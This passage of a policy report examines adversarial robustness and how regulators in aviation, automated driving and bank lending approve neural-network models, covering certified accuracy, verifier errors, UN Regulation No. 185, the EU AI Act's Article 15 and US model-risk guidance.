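| Images and budget per pixel value | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
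|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

*The network with the highest certified accuracy in each setting. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.*

Getting a proof means giving up a lot of accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best network in the table correctly classifies only 57.2% of unaltered images, compared with 93.6% for the leading adversarially trained model. However, the network's certified accuracy of 35.5% is a guaranteed minimum, while a stronger attack could still lower the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy of 75.3%.

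A larger network can also be harder to verify without being less robust. At 2/255, a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower one.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves only that the output stays the same for input changes within the stated budget, and that output may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the radius within which a smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong answer.

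The property being checked may be the wrong one. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the intruder was far away and slow. This violated the property but turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. Conversely, a network could satisfy every property on the list and still be unsafe in a situation the list leaves out. The proofs also concern one advisory at a time, so they do not show that an aircraft following a series of advisories will avoid a collision, or that its sensors have measured the intruder's distance correctly.

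Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, and two programs may round the same network differently. If one advisory beats another by only 0.00001, rounding on the aircraft's processor could reverse their order. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require every counterexample to stay strictly within the input limits. A developer can reduce the risk from rounding by requiring the winning score to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error.

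Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed program gave 94 such answers, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI model write it in two months.

Mistaken proofs are especially hard to notice. On one set of 200 problems, a verifier called ACT reported all 200 as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT had given ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, but nobody produced a counterexample here, so it received full marks. The competition's organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. For an aircraft, a checked proof would be much better evidence than an unchecked result.

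### Who decides whether an aircraft may use a network

In aviation, a company seeking approval must show the authority that its design meets the rules. In the United States, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set out its plans for machine learning in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The applicant must show that a system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. The evidence required grows with the harm a failure could do.

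Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program to a requirement for the whole aircraft. The FAA acknowledges that they cannot do this for a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Verification partly solves this problem by letting an engineer check the whole network against a requirement, such as "never advise clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead", without explaining any of the weights.

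The FAA proposes extensive stress testing and lists formal methods, including proofs of this kind, as a research topic. It does not mention adversarial inputs or set a minimum level of robustness. Companies are to start with less critical systems and agree on the evidence with the FAA project by project. The agency thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years.

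The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards general rules. It published its first proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 and opened it for three months of comments, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal concerns AI that assists people or works alongside them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

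EASA wrote the proposal in response to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems, which calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The section does not apply directly to aircraft, but EU aviation rules have to take it into account. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA includes robustness testing in the evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions it is designed for. Such testing could mainly cover sensor noise and unusual flight conditions, so it might not include deliberate attacks.

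Two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing a more detailed standard for developing aviation systems with machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In August 2025 they expected to publish it in June 2026, according to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The same group plans to publish a separate report on the information security of aviation AI by that date. Until the standard is finished, a company that wants to put a neural network in an aircraft has to agree with the authority on how much testing or proof is enough.

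## Who approves a driverless car

A driverless car can reach the market under one of two systems. In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle's design before the maker may sell the vehicle (type approval). In the United States, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards (self-certification), and the regulator usually steps in only after a problem appears. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, one for type approval and one that countries can adapt to either system.

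UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, and countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to write into national law, according to the law firm Covington's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). Both regulations cover systems that do all of the driving under certain conditions, including those that ask a person to take over when the conditions end, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

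### When the rules take effect

Early reports gave different dates for when the rules would enter into force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, from UN News, said about a month after the vote. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, said late 2026 or early 2027.

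The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. As of December 2026, no authority can yet approve a car under it.

The global regulation needed no waiting period after the forum's vote. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the vote itself establishes the regulation, and each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides not to adopt it has to tell the forum why.

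| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Route to market | Type approval | Type approval or self-certification |
| Legal effect | Binding in countries that apply it | None until a country puts it into national law |
| Position in December 2026 | Not in force; due around 30 January 2027 | Established in June 2026 |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already provides for type approval of fully automated vehicles. Guidance on applying the two UN texts is still unfinished. According to the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the forum was to consider the guidance in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027.

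### What the maker has to supply

The two texts ask for the same main kinds of evidence:

1. The maker needs a safety management system, the procedures by which it finds and controls hazards throughout the life of the car. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
2. It writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
3. It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and shows that its simulator is realistic enough to support the conclusions it draws.
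4. After the cars go on sale, it monitors them, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authorities. Each car also carries a recorder for safety-related data.

The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver within its operational design domain (the roads, weather, lighting and traffic the maker designed it for). No set figure defines how safe such a driver is. Proposed guidance would have makers explain how they determine and apply the comparison, according to a list of working papers from GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

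The drafters chose this approach deliberately. In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley likewise found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft template and quoted requirements such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

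An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping has both specific and general requirements. A tester can measure the specific ones, such as the distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead, in many situations. The general ones have no strict measure of success. For these, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends that the maker show how the system responds in relevant situations and support its argument with numbers.

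Suppose a maker claims that stickers on a stop sign will not make its car drive through a junction without stopping. It might argue that it trained the detector on signs with adversarial patches, that the car remembers a sign after one detection, and that its map also marks the junction. Its evidence could include attacks designed against the trained detector, track tests with printed patches at normal speeds, and a count of how often the map is out of date. An assessor could object that the map would not show a temporary stop sign at roadworks, or that all the patches were made with one attack method. A fixed test would seldom allow for such objections, but they help only if the assessor knows enough to raise them.

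### Whether an assessor can challenge the argument

The best reason to use safety cases is that no fixed list of tests can cover everything a car might meet. Makers can also tune a system to pass a published test, much as image classifiers trained to resist one attack then failed against another. A safety case can change with the system and combine several kinds of evidence. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the British law firm Shoosmiths, similarly states that no single method of validation is enough.

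The maker writes the safety argument, chooses most of the evidence and knows the system far better than the authority. It also has a commercial reason to look hardest for evidence that supports approval. The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits and further tests. Under proposed guidance, an assessor could base confirmatory tests on the claims in the safety case and run them inside, outside or at the edge of the operational design domain. The same proposals, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would not require testing organisations to hold laboratory accreditation.

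Confirmatory tests can reveal weaknesses in the argument that a car is safe, but they cannot replace a good argument. By the 3/n rule, a car that correctly handles 100 randomly chosen situations could still fail in up to about 3% of them, which would be terrible for a car that meets thousands of junctions a month. A few tests aimed at the argument's weakest claim would probably be more informative than random ones.

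The regulation's wording may also make assessment harder. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements had no matching instructions for assessors, and that some instructions had no matching requirement. An authority's expertise also matters outside its own country. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on the competence of authorities would also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad. The UK's representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval. If that authority fails to challenge a safety case properly, it could therefore open several markets to the car.

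Monitoring after approval can find mistakes that the approval process missed, and drafters are looking for warning signs that appear before a crash. A European Commission paper tested two such signs on a dataset containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832 (guessing would give 0.5). But a car can misread a speed limit, or enter an empty closed lane as Waymo's did, while keeping a safe distance from everything around it, and neither measure would then reveal the error.

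### Where robustness to attack could enter

GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the two UN texts and their guidance do not mention adversarial examples or adversarial training. Summaries can leave out clauses, but Sidley's account of the draft template's main requirements does not mention either topic. The rules do cover perception in general terms, requiring the system to "detect and respond to objects and events" that matter for its driving. That includes a stop sign that is hard to read, whether because of rain or vandalism.

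Proposed guidance covers some perception problems in more detail. Under one UK proposal, a car would need a way to detect and respond to instructions from police and others who direct traffic, including through lights, sirens and written signs. The maker could rely partly on remote staff for this. The summaries contain no comparable detail about signs that someone has altered to fool a classifier.

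A maker also has to consider reasonably foreseeable conditions. Researchers have published attacks on sign classifiers since 2017 and have since fooled some commercial cars, so an authority could reasonably treat altered signs as foreseeable. A maker might reply that such attacks are rare, and SAE International has proposed monitoring guidance that would have makers judge performance problems by their frequency and severity. That works for glare or rain, whose frequency a maker can estimate from past driving, but less well for attacks, because their past rarity is weak evidence about the future.

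Robustness to attacks could also become part of the approval process through UN Regulation No. 155, which requires makers to manage cybersecurity risks to their vehicles. But a security team that concentrates on software and wireless connections may leave a sticker on a sign out of its threat model, because the sticker does not break into the car's computer or send it a false message.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera that cannot read a sign in low sun. It leaves attacks that exploit a vehicle's security weaknesses to cybersecurity standards. Altered signs could therefore go untested, because safety engineers see them as attacks and security engineers see them as perception errors. The simplest remedy is for the maker to make one team responsible for testing them.

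Adversarial training may fit most naturally under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. According to *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, from the British standards body BSI, the specification addresses dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from an AI component, systematic errors and hardware faults. A classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign has given an inadequate output, whatever the cause. The specification also defines nine safety properties for data, including how well the data represent real conditions. A maker could use these properties to explain why its training set contains altered signs. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the safety of automated driving as a whole and outlines cybersecurity considerations, but BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* notes that it exempts systems already in use or development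 when it was published.

Following an ISO document can provide evidence for a safety case, but it does not amount to type approval. The EU's AI Act has little direct effect, because its rules on high-risk systems apply to vehicles mainly through separate vehicle legislation.

One change proposed in the UN's work on AI in vehicles, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add the risk that someone maliciously alters data sent to a car by roadside sensors, map services or remote systems. The car could then fail to perceive something or make a wrong decision. This risk involves an attacker, but one who alters incoming data rather than a physical sign that the car's own camera sees.

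### What happens when the maker retrains the system

Each round of adversarial training changes a system that an authority may already have approved. According to a UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model counts as a new version, and the maker must verify, validate and assess it again before sending it to cars as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156.

This is a sensible precaution, because training against one weakness can make a model worse at something else, as the traffic-sign experiments showed. But repeating the assessment takes time, and cars on the road keep the known weakness until it is finished. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that makers run an AI management system, with rules for data, testing, changes and monitoring, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. That would speed up repairs but rely more on the makers' own checks.

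Those checks are harder for some newer "end-to-end" systems, which use one AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to driving decisions. Japan has warned that it can be difficult to reproduce such a model's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The Tempe investigators could follow the changing labels for the pedestrian second by second, but an end-to-end model might have no such labels to record. Japan proposes identifying the problems first and then deciding whether these systems need their own requirements. End-to-end AI is on the list of topics for a second phase of UN work, which is due to deliver draft amendments by January 2029.

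### The United States

A maker can sell a driverless car in the United States without federal approval. The maker certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and windscreen wipers. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system must drive. A car with ordinary controls can therefore meet every federal standard even if no official has examined its driving software.

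Makers need an exemption if a design breaks one of the standards, for instance by having no pedals or steering wheel. NHTSA now sets operating conditions for exempted driverless cars and can change them as the technology develops, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). This resembles prior approval more than self-certification does, but it applies only to vehicles that need an exemption.

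For other cars, the main federal controls come after sale. Makers and operators must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall. Between June and the end of 2025, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. Following up on the reports contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. The crash counts are a poor measure of the systems' relative safety because they do not account for how far the cars drove. Crash reporting could also miss a successful attack that only made a car brake or ignore a speed limit.

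States decide whether and how driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits, so its Department of Motor Vehicles could bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 without waiting for a federal recall. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

The United States voted for the UN template, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the text into American law. A federal safety standard must set objective requirements with objective tests, whereas a safety case is an argument that an assessor has to judge. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving, which would also have to be objective. For adversarial robustness, a test with a fixed set of signs and a fixed attack could qualify. It would be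 easy to enforce, but makers could train against the published attack and remain vulnerable to others, so NHTSA would need to update the test regularly or keep some of the attacks secret.

NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters include safety cases, work zones and advanced testing methods, and the agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

### Who answers after a crash

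National law, not approval, determines who pays compensation or faces prosecution after a crash. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts much the same principle. A company, typically the maker or software developer, must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. A person in the car who can take over is immune from prosecution for how it drives while the system is in control. This immunity ends when they take over, or if they fail to respond in time to a request to do so. A licensed operator must oversee any journey with nobody in that role. As of 2025, the government aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

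Compensation comes under a separate British law from 2018. The insurer pays a person injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the injured person does not first have to find out whether the camera, the software or the operator caused the crash. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold relevant information, which gives its managers a reason to include bad test results in a safety case.

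A person supervising a test car has much less protection. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An American maker can still face a civil claim under state law, even if it meets the federal safety standard.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the carmaker and, if defective driving software caused the harm, against the company that supplied it. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it without excessive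 difficulty.

Suppliers' responsibility is less settled in the approval rules. The UK has suggested that a driving system could be approved as a separate unit under Regulation No. 185, so that authorities need not assess it again for every model of car. The UK acknowledges in its paper that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear. This matters for robustness because a supplier may train a sign detector on images from one camera, and the carmaker may then install another that makes the same adversarial patches more effective.

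The directive could also give makers a reason to prepare for attacks. If a vandal alters a sign and a defective car then causes a crash, the vandal's part in it does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. The claimant would still have to persuade a court that the car was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Published attacks would help the claimant, as would evidence that training on patches makes such attacks less successful. The maker could answer that this training made its detector worse on ordinary signs and would have caused more crashes than it prevented. That defence would be convincing only if the maker had tested the detector with and without the training before the crash.

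## Who approves a credit or fraud model

In the European Union and the United States, a bank can usually start using a model that scores loan applications or flags fraud without an authority's approval, unless the model also determines how much capital the bank must hold. The company that built the model, or the bank, tests it and signs it off. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of models that score individual borrowers to guard against adversarial examples, but it exempts models for detecting fraud. American guidance covers both kinds of model, but banks do not have to follow it.

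### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act places most of its obligations on high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. Article 15 requires the provider of such a system, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into use, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it for as long as the system is in use.

Paragraph 4 covers accidental failures, meaning errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a credit bureau's computer sending a debt in cents instead of euros. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate ones, in which people exploit a system's weaknesses to change its outputs. It calls for measures against tampering with training data and against adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte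 and colleagues (2025) compared these provisions with machine-learning research, which makes a similar distinction. They found shortcomings in the provisions and hoped to inform the standards and benchmarks that are supposed to fill in the details.

Article 15 sets no minimum score and does not mention adversarial training. It requires measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate", and those measures must suit the risks. A lender could therefore argue that checking payslips and limiting repeat applications protect its model better than retraining would.

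Paragraph 5 probably covers a dishonest applicant too, though this is less clear. The applicant chose the false income to obtain a wrong decision, and nobody authorised the lie, so it probably counts as an adversarial example. However, the paragraph concerns "unauthorised third parties", and a lender invites applicants to fill in its form. A provider might add that a model which approves a loan based on a false income has worked correctly on the record it received. A provider that took this narrower view could protect its computers against intruders and never test what happens when applicants inflate their income.

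Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which they tested it. Neither requirement specifies an attack or a perturbation budget, so two providers could report results that a bank cannot compare.

Companies that sell scoring software may have another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The 2026 amendments to the Act refer to the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting the Article 15 requirements, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. A bank buying such software should check whether the declaration covers false applications as well as break-ins.

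### Which financial models are high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it leaves out loans to companies. *Essential Services*, a European Commission page of examples, includes models that score people for consumer loans and mortgages. A credit agency's scoring model also counts as high-risk, even if another company makes the lending decision. Systems that only monitor existing loans or value collateral do not count.

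The Commission does not treat a tool that shows applicants how particular answers may affect their chance of approval as high-risk, provided it plays no part in the credit assessment. A dishonest applicant could use such a tool to try out different incomes, much as a black-box attacker queries a model. The provider of the scoring model would still have to take that risk into account under Article 15.

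The list also makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026, are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* says the exception applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. A credit-scoring system remains high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud, unless the fraud-detection part is really a separate system with its own purpose.

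This result is odd from a security point of view, because criminals actively try to fool fraud models. But the relevant part of the list concerns access to essential services, and a mistaken refusal can deny someone a mortgage. Banks also have a financial reason to make their fraud models robust, since they often bear the losses. They have less reason to worry about customers whose genuine payments they block.

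The exception can also leave a gap in the evidence for a credit model. If a provider relies on a separate fraud model to catch false income claims, the credit model's resistance to dishonest applicants depends on a system that Article 15 does not cover. The provider would need to test attacks against the two models together, because an applicant has to get past both.

### How a provider assesses its own model

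Under Article 43, as published by the European Commission, providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body. The procedure is in Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the model meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15.
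3. It verifies that the way it developed the model, and its plan for monitoring the model in use, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. This is self-certification, as with American cars, but the provider declares that it has met a general duty rather than passed a fixed test.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, come under stricter rules. If no harmonised standard or equivalent specification exists, or the provider has not fully applied it, an outside assessor called a notified body must examine the system. A credit model does not need an outside assessor even when no standard exists, but its provider then has less guidance on what counts as good enough.

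The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring without a new law. It would have to consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies. Notified bodies are not preparing for this yet. The 2026 amendments created a list of codes for the kinds of system a notified body may assess, and biometrics is the only high-risk use from Annex III with its own codes.

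Authorities can still inspect a model once it is in use. For banks, the national financial supervisor normally does this. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain a model's documentation, and since the 2026 amendments they request it through the supervising authority.

### When the rules start

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because standards and national authorities were not ready, lawmakers postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit models, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. European banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

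The Commission originally proposed that the rules start only once the standards were available, and by December 2027 at the latest, as the leasing federation Leaseurope explains in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Providers now know when they must comply, but they may have to do so before the standards are finished.

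Models already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of model rather than each copy, so a company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to other banks for years. If a bank later finds that applicants can fool an exempt model, fixing it might end the exemption. Retraining the same network on altered applications may not count as a significant design change, but removing the entries that applicants can falsify probably would. Some lenders may therefore prefer not to fix an old model.

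A substantial modification to a model requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider that expects to update such a model with new adversarial examples should therefore describe those updates in advance.

The 2028 date matters little for cars and aircraft because the Act leaves them to their own sector laws, apart from a few provisions. One of these is new and lets countries allow tests in real conditions. According to the preamble to the EUR-Lex text, the sector laws will in time include requirements like those in Articles 8 to 15. The amendments also require the drafters of more aviation rules to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

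### What the European standards could add

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that they meet those requirements.

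The draft European standards prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, are especially relevant to Article 15. Because they are drafts, neither yet gives a provider this presumption, and their content can change before publication. For now, a lender cannot rely on either for the minimum score that Article 15 omits, or for a clear answer on whether regulators will expect adversarial training.

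Article 15 does not require the drafters to set a numerical threshold, and a useful one would be hard to choose. The two studies of loan data showed that the same ε can allow very different lies about income, so requiring "at least 80% robust accuracy" would not be enough on its own. A standard for high-risk systems in general also has to suit models for hiring and education, so it would be easier to specify how providers should choose and report an attack than to set one pass mark for every model.

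The committees' decisions will matter because most companies will probably treat the finished standards as the rules. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*). Borrowers' organisations also have an interest in the standards, because a test that rewards catching dishonest applicants without counting honest ones refused by mistake would encourage lenders to build models that refuse too many honest applicants.

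### The American guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervise banks' models in the United States. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced SR 11-7, the main American guidance on banks' models since 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's bulletin 2026-13, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

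The guidance covers conventional statistical models and machine learning, including models for detecting fraud. It excludes simple fixed rules, such as blocking every card payment above a certain amount. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The agencies planned to ask banks and the public for information on banks' use of AI.

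Because of these boundaries, the guidance may cover only part of a loan decision. For example, a language model might read an applicant's payslip and pass the income to a conventional scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model, including the quality of its inputs, but not the language model, which a forged payslip might fool. The agencies expect the bank to handle the language model through its general risk management.

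Banks check a model in several ways under the guidance:

1. Developers test whether it works as intended, for example on loans from a later period than the training data.
2. Validators assess its design and assumptions, usually before first use. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it can limit how it uses the model or monitor it more closely.
3. Staff compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did.
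4. They keep monitoring it as customers, products and markets change.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed. These experts can work for the bank. The agencies care more about how rigorous the review is than about which department does it.

None of this mentions adversarial inputs, but a good validator could test for them. A credit model may depend on applicants reporting their income truthfully. A validator could test this dependence by raising the stated income on rejected applications by $5,000, $10,000 and $25,000, and counting how many the model then approves. If it approves many, the bank could verify more incomes, make the model rely less on income, or train it on altered applications.

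Ordinary monitoring could easily miss this kind of deception. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans, of which 20% would normally default, but 50 of the borrowers lied to get past the model, and 60% of those 50 default. The bank should expect about 2,020 defaults instead of 2,000, and chance typically moves the total by about 40. But if all 50 are among 200 borrowers whose incomes nobody verified, that group should have about 60 defaults instead of 40. Chance typically moves that number by less than 6, so the bank would probably notice the increase if it looked at the group separately.

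### How much the American guidance binds a bank

Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A supervisor therefore could not object to a credit model simply because nobody had tested it against attacks before use, but could act if the bank's neglect threatened serious losses.

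The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It does not cover online lenders that are not banks, whereas the EU's credit-scoring rules apply whether or not the lender is a bank.

The two systems also start from different harms. The American guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, such as losses to the bank from bad decisions. This definition is a good reason to include fraud models, but it gives less weight to applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, because the bank may lose little by refusing them.

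### One loan model under both systems

A bank with $50 billion in assets might build a neural network that scores personal loan applications from credit histories and applicants' stated income. If the bank used it in both places after December 2027, the responsibilities would be as follows.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | The bank, which is both provider and user | The bank |
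| Tests | The bank, against Article 15 and the other requirements | Developers, then validators who challenge their work |
| Signs off | The bank, in a declaration of conformity | The bank, under its own policies |
| Inspects | Normally the national financial supervisor | The bank's federal supervisor |
| Answers to a refused applicant | The bank | The bank |

A bank in the EU must also assess how a credit-scoring system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it for the first time. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded researchers that shows what this might involve. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numerical scores. It doesn't average the ratings across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk of discrimination.

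If the bank buys the model, the seller normally becomes the provider under EU law and signs the declaration. A bank that substantially modifies the model may become the provider. The original seller must then give the bank technical documentation and access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failures. Since the 2026 amendments, a seller that refuses can face a fine.

American banks are in a weaker position. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks have vendors' models validated and keep monitoring them, even when the vendor withholds the code, data or methods. Without the code, a bank can attack a model only as a black box, by submitting altered applications and seeing how the scores change. A bank would be sensible to negotiate the right to run such tests before signing the contract.

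### What a refused applicant can do

Outcome checks rarely reveal that a bank wrongly refused someone, because the bank sees whether approved borrowers miss payments but never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, a bank could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject, but some of those loans would lose money. The American guidance recommends comparing predictions with real outcomes but does not discuss the missing outcomes of refused applicants.

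The applicant therefore often has to find the mistake. American law gives refused applicants the right to know the specific reasons for the decision and to dispute errors in a credit report. Under the AI Act, people significantly affected by a high-risk system can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. EU data protection law also lets people contest some fully automated decisions and request human review. These rights don't require a bank to grant the loan.

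Compensation for a refused loan is less certain. The EU's new product liability rules do not cover purely financial loss, but an applicant might have a claim under discrimination or data protection law, depending on what went wrong. To show that adversarial training caused the refusal, the applicant would need to know how the model scored similar honest applications before and after the training. Only the bank or its supplier is likely to have that information.

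Explanations can also help people deceive the model. An applicant who learns that their income was too low can reapply and claim a higher one. Withholding the reason would keep honest applicants from correcting mistakes, so the bank should verify the new income instead.

### Flexible duties or fixed tests

The main argument for flexible duties is that lenders face different attacks. One lender may verify every income while another relies on what applicants type, so a test that suits one could be pointless for the other. The American agencies also note that a practice may work at one bank and be ineffective at another. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly argues for adjusting robustness and other controls in proportion to the risk. Lenders could also train their models to pass a fixed test, just as carmakers could.

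But under a flexible duty the company usually decides what is enough to meet it, and its interests can differ from its customers'. Suppose adversarial training prevents 200 bad loans that would have cost a bank $4,000 each, but also leads it to refuse 500 more good borrowers who would each have brought in $600. The bank saves $800,000 and gives up $300,000, so it gains $500,000, while 500 people lose loans they would have repaid. An internal reviewer concerned only with the bank's losses would approve the change.

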